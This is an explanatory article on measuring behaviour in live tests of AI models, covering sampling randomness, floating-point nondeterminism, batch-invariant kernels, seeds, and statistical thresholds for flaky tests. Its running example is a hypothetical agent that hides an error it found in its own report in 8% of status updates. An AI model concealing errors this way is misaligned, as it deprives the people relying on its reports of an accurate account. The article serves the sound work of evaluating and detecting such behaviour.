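# Measuring rather than asserting behaviour in live tests of AI models

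## Live tests, and what a single pass or failure shows

A live test is an automated software test that calls a real AI model and checks its behaviour. Developers of products built on language models use live tests to see whether a change to the instructions, the tools or the model has altered the product's behaviour. Safety evaluators use them to see whether a model will do something it should not. Most software tests compare a program's output with an expected output and give the same result every time. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a live test can fail today and pass tomorrow even though nobody has changed anything. Test builders handle this variation in different ways, depending on how much a single pass or failure can show.

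Many teams avoid the problem by replacing the model with a stub, a piece of code that returns canned answers. This is fast and perfectly repeatable, but it leaves out the model, which makes the decisions. Red Hat's *behavioral testing for ai agents* (2026) says that tests with a stubbed model check the scaffolding around an agent and leave the agent itself untested. (An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database.) In the documentation for LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, *integration testing* reserves stubs for small tests of ordinary code and uses real calls to check that the whole assembly works. It adds that agent projects lean towards real calls because they chain many components together, and they then have to cope with the model's variation.

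### From prompt to verdict

In a hypothetical case, an agent writes a report and later finds an error in it while doing other work. Someone then asks the agent for a status update, and the evaluator wants to know whether the update will mention the error.

The test first sends the model a prompt containing the agent's instructions, the material about the report and the request for an update. The model answers, perhaps after a few tool calls. The test stores all messages, tool calls and results in a transcript. A detector, which can be a few lines of code, a second model or a person, then reads the transcript and returns a verdict of "concealed" or "disclosed". Finally, the test checks a condition, called the assertion, and fails if it is false. One attempt by the model at the task is called a trial. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, also uses the word "trial"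 but calls the detector a "grader".

Suppose that this agent conceals the error in 8% of trials and discloses it in the rest. This 8% is the rate of concealment, or the probability that the agent conceals the error in any one trial. Evaluators can't look this rate up, so they have to estimate it from trials. An evaluator who found 16 concealments in 200 trials would estimate it as 16/200, or 8%. Suppose also, for now, that the detector never makes a mistake, so that all the uncertainty comes from the model.

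### Why the answer is a random draw

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the process apart. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

    p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the developer chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high temperature spreads it out. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-support agent has four possible next moves, each treated as a single token, and their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

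| Next move | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The computer now generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 makes the agent look up the order, and a number from 0.637 up to 0.839 makes it escalate. So the same agent, with the same customer and the same scores, escalates about one time in five. At temperature 0, the software usually picks the highest-scoring token without a random draw, although the machines that serve the model can still introduce small differences.

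The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The concealment rate of 8% is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all possible answers that leave the error out. Nobody can compute that sum, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of only 20 tokens. An evaluator can instead sample some answers and count how many leave the error out.

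A different token may only change the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change the action taken. The result of that action then becomes part of the text from which the model chooses its next action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one trial and "active" or "pending" in another. These nearly identical queries return different lists of customers, and everything the agent does afterwards starts from that list.

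Measurements suggest that trials of the same task often diverge early, though how often depends heavily on the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 trials in all, at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model. When two trials of the same task diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases. The final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time. These models were of the GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generation, and newer ones may be more consistent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) instead measures the share of tasks on which trials had diverged by the second step, and finds about half for a Llama model but only 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. In all four models in that study,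 longer paths were associated with more distinct sequences of actions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) looks at single tokens and finds that trials with ordinary sampling typically diverge even sooner, within the first tokens after the prompt.

Developers can write tests that tolerate some of this variation. LangChain advises them to check the structure of a response, such as which tools the agent called and with what kind of arguments, rather than the exact wording. A test written this way won't fail because the model wrote "Hi" instead of "Hello". This is little help with the status update, because the content itself varies, including whether the agent mentions the error.

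### Two naive assertions

Someone who has only tested ordinary software will probably write one of these:

```python
def test_model_conceals():
    assert detector(run_trial())        # passes 8% of the time

def test_model_does_not_conceal():
    assert not detector(run_trial())    # passes 92% of the time
```

An evaluator might build a scenario meant to provoke concealment, see it happen once, and write `test_model_conceals` to check that the scenario still works. The test fails 92 times in 100, though nothing changes between the runs that fail and those that pass. A test that can pass and fail on the same version of the code is called flaky, and Yagubyan describes unit tests that assert on the outputs of varying agents as "flaky by design".

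By that definition, `test_model_does_not_conceal` is exactly as flaky. For either test, the chance that two executions in a row disagree is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%. But this test is the more dangerous of the two because it nearly always passes and so looks reliable. A model that never conceals passes every time, and the model in the example passes 92% of the time. If the evaluator began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely, one pass should raise the probability of the harmless one only from 50% to 52%. The test is also poor at detecting a change for the worse. If an update to the model doubled the concealment rate to 16%, the test would still pass 84% of the time. In *evals are not flaky tests*, t0yv0 (2025) warns that a pass or failure is an estimate of an unknown probability, and that people easily fool themselves into thinking a test is reliable because a few results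 came out well.

### What a clean record rules out

The natural reply is to repeat the trial a few times and see whether the model ever conceals. How much this shows has an exact answer, and it comes from medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, consider a small trial of a new treatment in which no patient suffers the side effect that the doctors fear. If the true rate of the side effect is π, the probability of n patients in a row without it is (1 − π)^n. Find the value of π at which that probability is 5%. Any higher rate would have made the clean record rarer still, so this value serves as an upper bound with 95% confidence:

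    upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% describes the method, which produces a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. The following numbers are for trials of the agent instead of patients, and for concealment instead of the side effect.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the concealment rate | Chance of so clean a record if the true rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 92% |
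| 10 | 26% | 43% |
| 36 | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.02% |

One clean trial rules out almost nothing. Ten clean trials are still compatible with an agent that conceals a quarter of the time, though many developers would find them reassuring. The agent in the example would produce ten clean trials in 43% of attempts, and the bound drops below its real rate only at 36 trials. For larger numbers of trials, n, the bound is close to 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a single concealment. Carter and Woolson warn researchers in their own field against calling a treatment harmless because a few patients came through unhurt.

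Asserting on a single result per test works even less well in real projects, which have many tests. If fifty independent tests each pass 92% of the time, all fifty will pass in 0.92^50, or about 1.5%, of runs of the whole set. On average four tests fail per run, usually different ones each time. If failures tend to occur together, for instance because one shared instruction causes several of them, runs in which every test passes will be somewhat more common, but hardly common enough to be useful.

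t0yv0 turns the question round and asks how reliable each test must be if engineers want a 90% chance that no random failure disturbs them. With N independent tests, each may fail at most 1 − 0.9^(1/N) of the time. That is 0.66% for 16 tests and 0.01% for 1,024. For the suite of fifty it comes to 0.21%, and by Carter and Woolson's formula an evaluator would need some 1,400 clean trials of each test to establish, with 95% confidence, that it is that reliable. For 0.01%, t0yv0 puts the figure at roughly 30,000 clean trials, at 90% confidence and with a slightly different method. Few teams could pay for this, and in any case it would only help with behaviours that are truly that rare. An agent that conceals 8% of the time will not meet the standard however carefully someone writes the test.

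### Ordinary flaky tests and random systems

Software engineers have long dealt with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same version of the code. In *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses*, Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues (2022) reviewed 651 articles and posts about them. They report that Google once found about 16% of its tests flaky, and that at GitHub in 2020 flaky tests broke at least one build for one in eleven commits. On their account, a test gives useful feedback only if it has the same outcome every time it runs on the same code. Typical causes of flakiness are parts of a program that run at the same time and interfere with each other, and tests that work only in a certain order. Or a test may check a web page after one second when the page sometimes needs two. The engineer can fix this by making the test wait for the page, without changing the program.

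*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares tests of agents that pass once and fail the next time to these flaky tests. The symptom is the same, but the usual fix of repairing the test doesn't work for agents. Repairing the status update test won't remove the 8%, because it comes from the agent's own behaviour, and users will meet it too. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) bases a different way of testing on this point, arguing that ordinary practice treats flakiness as a defect to remove, while an agent's randomness is a feature of the system under test. Rasheed and colleagues excluded studies of deliberately randomised algorithms from their review. The standard advice on flaky tests therefore comes from a literature that left out the case most similar to a live test.

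The boundary is not sharp. Rasheed and colleagues also cite a survey of Mozilla developers in which some flaky tests were caused by the program rather than the test. A live test can also be flaky for ordinary reasons, such as when the connection to the model times out or a database that the agent reads has changed overnight. An evaluator should keep these failures separate from concealments, since a timeout is no evidence about what the agent would have written. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, distinguishes two kinds of flaky test. In the first, each outcome is an independent draw with the same probabilities, like the toss of a biased coin, and the usual statistics apply. In the second, something hidden changes between executions, and the usual statistics can mislead. All the arithmetic above is based on the first kind. If the company behind the model replaces the model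 halfway through a hundred trials, the 3% bound describes neither the old model nor the new one.

Consistent results also don't show that a model behaves well. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that consistency is independent of correctness, since an agent can fail in the same way every time. If an agent concealed the error in every trial, `test_model_conceals` would give a perfectly consistent result.

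### What one failure does show

If `test_model_does_not_conceal` fails once, and the detector is right, the evaluator has a transcript in which the agent concealed an error, which proves that it can happen. Böhme paraphrases the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to the effect that testing can show the presence of faults but never their absence, and the same is true of live tests. For some behaviours, such as wiping a customer's database, one failure in a test needs attention whatever the rate. But one failure is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. At 95% confidence, one concealment in one trial excludes only rates below 5%.

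A very large change also shows in very few trials. Suppose a careless edit to the instructions raises the concealment rate from 8% to 90%. Three trials will then all show concealment 73% of the time, compared with about once in 2,000 attempts at the old rate. Anthropic makes this argument to teams that put off testing because they think they need hundreds of tasks. It says that most changes early in development have large effects, which small samples are enough to detect. Three trials are too few to detect a change of ordinary size. If the rate rises from 8% to 12%, the chance that all three show no concealment only falls from 78% to 68%.

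Evaluators can respond in four main ways. First, they can try to make the model repeatable, so that the same prompt always produces the same answer and an ordinary assertion works again. Second, they can keep pass or fail but base it on many trials and a statistical threshold. Red Hat, for example, repeats a query eight times and passes the agent if it picks the right tool in a set share of the runs, such as at least 85%. Third, they can stop passing or failing the model and measure how often the behaviour occurs, reporting 16 concealments in 200 trials, for instance, as a rate of 8% with a range of uncertainty. Fourth, they can apply assertions only to their own detection pipeline, which runs trials, stores transcripts, applies the detector and counts the verdicts. They might require it to flag a transcript already known to contain a concealment, for example. Evaluators who do this usually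 measure the rate as well.

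## The case for making the model repeatable

With a repeatable model, a live test would behave like any other software test. `test_model_does_not_conceal` would give the same result until somebody changed something, so if the result changed after an edit, the developer would know that the edit was responsible. If the agent concealed the error, the developer could replay the failure until they found the cause.

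The best-known argument for making models repeatable is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. It criticises engineers who dismiss small numerical differences because models are random anyway, and who loosen the tolerance of a failing test instead of asking why it failed. Some of those differences are real bugs, and the company thinks engineers can trace and remove their causes. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations, safety audits and regression tests among the uses that need identical outputs. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders with the same set-up could rerun a request and check the answer bit for bit.

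Repeatability would also let developers check that reorganising the code around the agent hasn't accidentally changed what the model sees. If the model and its tools are repeatable, the transcripts from before and after the change should be identical to the last character, and a single difference would reveal a mistake. A test based on rates would need a great many trials to detect such a small change, and it would sometimes raise a false alarm.

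### Why temperature zero is not enough

The obvious way to make a model repeatable is greedy decoding, which means setting the temperature to 0. This removes the random draw, but arithmetic still makes the answers vary, both on hosted services and on a developer's own machines.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a machine with three digits adds 1230 and 23.4. The exact answer is 1253.4, but the machine can only store 1250. Because each addition can lose digits in this way, the order of the additions affects the total:

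    (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
    0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, adding 0.1 to a number that large leaves it unchanged. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, though the true sum is zero. A model's score for a token comes from a long series of such sums, usually in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

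The order varies because a server usually processes requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. Batching is efficient because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run models are fastest when they do many calculations in parallel. Many kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, one core of the processor can compute one request's whole sum. In a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, hands them to different cores and adds the partial results at the end. The same numbers are then added in a different order, which can change the total.

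Thinking Machines Lab showed this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed, although mathematically the other rows do not affect it. Xin and colleagues describe another source of variation that matters for agents. Servers save time by reusing stored computations when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, as each step of an agent's work usually does. The amount of text reused also changes how the server groups the additions.

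This rarely affects the answer, because the most likely token is usually far ahead of the next one. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's two most likely next tokens were "know" and "have". On one set-up, "know" had the higher probability, by 49.75% to 43.91%, but on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore produced a different word on each set-up, and the model generated every later token from different preceding text.

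Gond and colleagues measured how quickly texts diverge after such a flip. They sent 350 requests to a Llama model one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server processed them in batches. Typically, the first few hundred tokens of the 512-token answers matched exactly. After the first mismatch, most pairs of answers matched for few or no tokens before the next mismatch.

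### Why the cause is the batch and not the timing

Engineers used to give a simpler explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab argues misses the main cause. In that explanation, a GPU's many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip adds their results in the order they arrive. The company quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of this view. When it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. Adding results in order of arrival requires a special operation, the atomic add, and the computation that produces a token typically doesn't use it.

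On this account, the server is deterministic in that it would return exactly the same answers if given exactly the same set of requests. This is no use to customers, because they control only their own requests and everybody else's traffic looks random to them.

Rounding is the underlying problem in both explanations, but the remedies differ. Controlling the batch wouldn't help if the timing of the cores were responsible. If the batch is responsible, an engineer can process one request at a time, which Gond and colleagues say works but makes serving far too slow. The engineer can instead write kernels that always add in the same order, however large the batch.

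### Batch-invariant kernels

*CoRun* (2026) calls a kernel batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever other requests share the batch and wherever it sits among them. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite three operations that involve sums. For matrix multiplication and a rescaling step called normalisation, it divided the work in one fixed way and accepted some loss of speed. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, was harder because the kernel has to split long texts among several cores to be fast. The usual method sets the number of parts to suit the free cores, such as four parts of 250 tokens for a text of 1,000. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, so the same text always gives three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232.

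The company then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens. With ordinary kernels, it got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". An assertion that looked for the word "Queens" at that point would have failed in 0.8% of trials, even at temperature 0. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

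That result comes from a single prompt on a single model, but others have confirmed the effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode, built on these kernels, for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the deterministic mode produced one.

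### How often the outcome changes

The verdict matters more to an evaluator than the wording, and it changes much less often. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0, under three levels of server load. With SGLang's normal settings, varying the load changed the text of Qwen3-30B's answer on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points for either model.

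Long chains of reasoning can be much less stable. Yuan and colleagues tested four smaller models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. Tossing a coin to decide whether each answer was right would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The length of the model's answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The two models that did not reason at length varied in accuracy by less than two points on the same problems. On a set of 500 problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's texts diverged, but its accuracy varied by only about one point, because chance averages out over more problems. The set-ups differ in hardware as well as batch size, so these figures overstate the effect of load alone on one server.

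Yuan and colleagues also tried computing with 32 bits instead of 16. This cut the share of diverging texts on the 500 problems to 2.2% but doubled the memory and time required. To save memory, a variant of their method stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 when it is used in the computation. With more digits, rounding less often determines which of two tokens the model picks, but only a fixed order of addition rules this out.

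Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested hosted models in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. They ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent outputs on every task. They could only speculate about the cause, because outsiders can't see how a provider's servers work. One possibility they suggested was that the servers process several customers' inputs together. A hosted service can also change its hardware or software between runs, so this may not explain all of the variation.

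### The falling price of repeatability

The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers from a small model in 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with its own, which fell to 42 seconds after it improved the attention kernel. The lab had made little effort to optimise its kernels. In the same month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

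Gond and colleagues object that these designs slow down every request for the sake of the few that need repeatability. In their measurements, a server running SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. It releases the tokens that match and returns to the last match when a token differs. With one deterministic request in eleven, it produced 911 tokens per second. *CoRun* also keeps the fast kernels, and pads batches with dummy entries so that they always have the same shape.

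Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the server breaks repeatability by switching between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance for the expected traffic. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. If these results hold up outside their own tests, speed is no longer a good reason for teams that run their own models to give up repeatability. Outputs are guaranteed to match only on the same hardware and software, with the same model and fixed choices.

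### What hosted services promise

Most developers don't run their own models, and the companies that serve them promise much less. OpenAI's 2023 guide to reproducible outputs describes a `seed`, a number that developers send with the prompt to fix the random draws. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same result. Each response also includes a code that identifies the server configuration, which changes a few times a year. If the seed, the settings and this code all match, the outputs will "mostly" be identical. Microsoft, which offers the same feature, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then.

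OpenAI may be ending even this limited support. In the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the company has marked the seed parameter as deprecated in its older interface, Chat Completions, and that the newer one, Responses, doesn't offer one. This is a user's account, not a company announcement.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, no longer lets developers choose a temperature. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, says the model doesn't support the setting and ignores any value sent to it. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a user who reached the model through Amazon's cloud got an error. A silently ignored value is worse for an evaluator, who may go on believing that the tests run at temperature 0. According to a blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes,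 Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic states that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

None of these services guarantees the same answer twice. For now, people who serve open models themselves can get exact repeatability, and so can AI companies that test their own models on their own servers. An outside evaluator of a closed model has to work with the variation.

### One seed is one trial

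Suppose an evaluator does have a perfectly repeatable server. Greedy decoding is one way to use it, and sampling with a fixed seed is another. LMSYS describes how SGLang makes sampling repeatable. It adds a pseudo-random amount g to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

    chosen token = argmax_i ( z_i / T + g_i ),   where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Each u is a number between 0 and 1 that the software computes from the seed. With this formula for g, every token appears with its usual probability across many seeds, but any one seed always gives the same token in the same place.

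Under a fixed seed, the agent in the example will either always conceal the error or never conceal it, and there is a 92% chance of picking a seed under which it never does. With such a seed, the evaluator can run the test 200 times and get 200 clean results. These results repeat a single trial, so they only put an upper bound of 95% on the concealment rate, whereas 200 independent clean trials would put the bound at 1.5%. The assertion is no longer flaky, but the evaluator still knows almost nothing about how often the agent conceals errors.

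The randomness also returns as soon as someone edits the prompt. Correcting a comma in the instructions slightly changes the scores, so the same seed can lead to a different text. If the new text is effectively an independent draw, there is a 15% chance that it differs from the old one in whether it mentions the error, even though the rate is still 8%. (The chance is lower if the two texts stay similar for a while, as they may with the same seed.) Developers learn to distrust an ordinary flaky test because it fails at odd moments, but this one fails right after an edit, so they will naturally blame the comma. A clean comparison of two versions was one of the main attractions of fixing the seed, but it compares only one trial of each.

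### Greedy decoding can have a different rate

Another problem with testing at temperature 0 is that users may never encounter the agent at that setting. Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support agent escalates about one case in five at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it always looks up the order, so a test at temperature 0 would miss the escalations.

Testing at temperature 0 can also overstate how often an agent fails. Suppose every status update that conceals the error opens with the same word, which has a probability of 8%, while honest updates open with one of twenty other words, each with a probability of 4.6%. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, so an agent that is honest 92% of the time would conceal the error in every trial. A result at temperature 0 is good evidence about deployment only if the deployed agent also runs at temperature 0.

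In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against deterministic testing in general. They argue that a model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so testing a single fixed answer leaves out the others. They report that deterministic tests underestimated the risk of rare but dangerous outputs, which appeared only when they sampled many answers and also varied the prompts. Because they changed both, it is hard to separate the effect of sampling from that of the new wording. Their argument is strong against relying on one greedy answer per prompt, but much weaker against sampling at the deployed temperature with many different seeds.

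### Tools and environments vary too

A repeatable model gives the same output only for the same input, and an agent gets much of its input from its tools. If the agent looks up the report before writing its status update, and the result includes the time of the lookup, the model's input differs on every run and the same seed can produce a different update. Search results also change from day to day, and two tools that run at the same time may return results in either order. A team that wants exact replay has to use simulated tools, as Yagubyan did, or store the tools' results and play them back. Holding more of the environment fixed makes the test less like what users will experience.

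### Numerical noise and measured rates

Rounding errors affect the draws by changing the tokens' probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated prompts 50 times in different batches and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations were in tokens with middling probabilities. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. At temperature 1, if a token's score changes by a small amount d, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 50% but only 0.01d when p is 99%.

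Fu and colleagues conclude that the noise will noticeably affect texts at ordinary temperatures, but it may have little effect on rates. If a token's probability varies between 49% and 51%, individual answers will change, but over many trials the token should still come up about half the time.

The results of Yuan and colleagues fit this reading. The reasoning model's accuracy varied by 9.15 points under greedy decoding, but by only 1.7 points when they averaged 16 sampled answers to each problem, and by 0.4 points with 64. They attribute the remaining variation largely to limited precision. But ordinary sampling alone could produce up to 2.3 points of variation with 16 answers and 1.1 with 64, and with 64 answers accuracy varied more in the 32-bit format than in BF16. Rounding errors seem to have changed which answers each set-up sampled without much changing the model's underlying accuracy.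 Yuan and colleagues advise sampling many answers and reporting error bars if the budget allows it, and using 32 bits when relying on a single greedy answer.

### Many seeds, all of them repeatable

Repeatability is still very useful for debugging. A stored transcript shows what the agent wrote when it concealed the error. On a repeatable server, a developer can also rerun the trial, stop at the sentence where the error should have appeared and look up which other tokens were likely there. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that arise only with certain batches, which are very hard to find if nobody can recreate the conditions. Even Joshi and colleagues call exact determinism extremely valuable for debugging and regression testing.

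An evaluator can make trials both repeatable and representative by using 200 seeds once each, at the deployed agent's temperature, instead of one seed 200 times. If 16 of the trials show concealment, the estimate is 8%, as it would be without seeds. A colleague can then rerun the set, get concealment under the same 16 seeds, and examine any of those trials to see what went wrong. This already works on some servers. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers to mathematics problems at temperature 1 on each of three models, and every answer replayed bit for bit in different batches. In their tests of SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded answers stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 cases where one other request used greedy decoding or a different sampling method.

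Running the same 200 seeds again doesn't make the estimate more precise; that takes new seeds. A developer who keeps adjusting the instructions until those 200 trials show no failures may also have fitted the instructions to those particular seeds. The final version should therefore be checked on seeds that weren't used while adjusting it.

The evaluator also can't assert that the count will stay at 16. If a harmless edit leads to 200 fresh draws at the same rate of 8%, the new count will fall between 9 and 23 about 95% of the time. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, someone has to decide how large a change in the count should make the test fail.

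## The case for pass or fail with a statistical threshold

With a statistical threshold, the developer decides before the trials begin what counts as a failure. The developer might decide, for example, that the test fails if the agent conceals the error in more than 2 of 20 trials, and then apply the same rule to every later version. This suits engineering teams, many of which change their code several times a day and have to accept or reject each change. Engineers are unlikely to study fifty tables of rates after every edit, but they can quickly read a red or green mark. A rule fixed in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result when people are keen to release.

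A team can make a pass or fail verdict as reliable as its budget allows by basing it on many trials instead of one. Developers of machine-learning libraries have used thresholds on random results for years, so their experience is a good starting point.

### How machine-learning projects deal with random results

A typical test of a machine-learning library trains a small model and asserts that its accuracy is above some bound, but training usually involves random choices. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, searched 345 projects for bug reports and code changes that dealt with flaky tests. They found 75, in 20 projects. Randomness in the algorithm caused 45 of them, and floating-point problems such as rounding caused only five. In one project, a test trained a program to play a simple game and asserted that its average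 score was above 20. The program sometimes tried a random move while learning, so the score occasionally fell below 20.

Developers had fixed these tests in many ways. The numbers add up to 79 because four reports contained two fixes each.

| Fix | Number |
|---|---|
| Adjust the threshold | 15 |
| Correct the test | 13 |
| Fix the random seed | 12 |
| Remove or disable the test | 10 |
| Mark the test as flaky, so that a failure triggers a retry | 10 |
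| Correct the program | 9 |
| Adjust the test's settings, such as the length of training | 8 |
| Other | 2 |

Adjusting the threshold was the most common fix, and developers often seem to have chosen the new value by intuition. In one project, an error-prone assertion required a value below 0.06, and the developers raised the limit to 0.07 after a few failures. Loosening every bound that causes trouble is risky, because in nine cases the flaky test had revealed a real bug and the developers corrected the program.

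To replace the guesswork, the team built a tool called FLASH. It runs a test with a different seed each time and records the value that the assertion checks, such as the accuracy, as well as whether the test passed. After 30 runs, it compares the first 10% of the values with the last 50%:

    z = (mean of early values − mean of late values) / √(variance of early mean + variance of late mean)

If z is small, the values have probably settled into a stable distribution and FLASH stops running the test. Otherwise it runs the test ten more times and checks again, up to a limit of 500 runs. It then uses the recorded values to estimate how often the assertion will fail. On 3,166 assertions, FLASH needed 45 runs on average, and 32 of the assertions failed. Dutta and colleagues judged that 11 of these were new flaky tests, and developers confirmed ten.

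The team decided against counting only passes and failures because it would take at least 100 runs to establish that an assertion fails less than 1% of the time. The recorded values contain more information than the verdicts. If the bound is 90% and the accuracy varies between 90.1% and 97%, the assertion is close to failing even if it has passed every time. Tests of agents usually produce no such values. A status update either mentions the error or leaves it out, and a disclosure doesn't show how close the agent came to concealing the error. The evaluator therefore has to count verdicts, which takes more trials.

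Some developers prefer a strict test that fails too often. In one project, FLASH proposed a wider tolerance for a fixed-seed test that failed whenever the sequence of random numbers changed. The developers refused because they wanted to inspect every failure and update the expected value themselves if the code was correct. This can work for a few tests with fixed seeds, but an agent that conceals the error in 8% of trials would give them too many failures to inspect.

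### How to choose the bound

*FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) presents a tool that calculates the bound in a test's assertion instead of leaving it to intuition. One example test asserted that the distance between random samples and the distribution they should follow was below 0.1, and it failed in 17 of 500 runs. The developers could have raised the bound to 0.15, the largest distance seen, but a later run might exceed that too. With a bound of 1.0, the test would hardly ever fail, but it would also miss real bugs.

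FLEX uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare floods. It selects the values above some high level and fits a curve to the amounts y by which they exceed it:

    P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, and if ξ is positive, extreme values are more common. From 100 runs of the example test, FLEX estimated that 99.9% of distances would be below 0.2. A million further runs were consistent with this estimate, and the developers accepted the new bound. If the tail is too heavy for the formula to give a useful bound, FLEX can base the bound on the observed extremes or recommend retries. It proposed fixes for 28 of 35 flaky tests. Dutta and colleagues sent 19 of these fixes to developers, who had accepted nine and rejected six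 by the time of publication.

FLEX assumes that the program is correct and that the test is at fault. For an agent, whether the behaviour is correct is what the test is meant to establish, so it cannot be assumed. If an edit had doubled the concealment rate from 4% to 8%, a tool that fits the bound to current behaviour would loosen the bound until the worse agent passed.

*Balancing Effectiveness and Flakiness of Non-Deterministic Machine Learning Tests* (Xia, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) describes FASER, a tool that also takes missed bugs into account. It estimates how often a test would fail by chance at each possible bound, and uses mutation testing, which inserts deliberate faults into the program, to estimate how many of those faults the test would catch. A tight bound catches more faults but fails more often by chance, so FASER looks for the best compromise. Xia's 2024 thesis of the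 same title reports that 23 of 87 tests had bounds that were too loose, apparently because developers were so keen to avoid false alarms that they risked missing serious bugs. Developers accepted 14 of the 19 tighter bounds that the team sent them.

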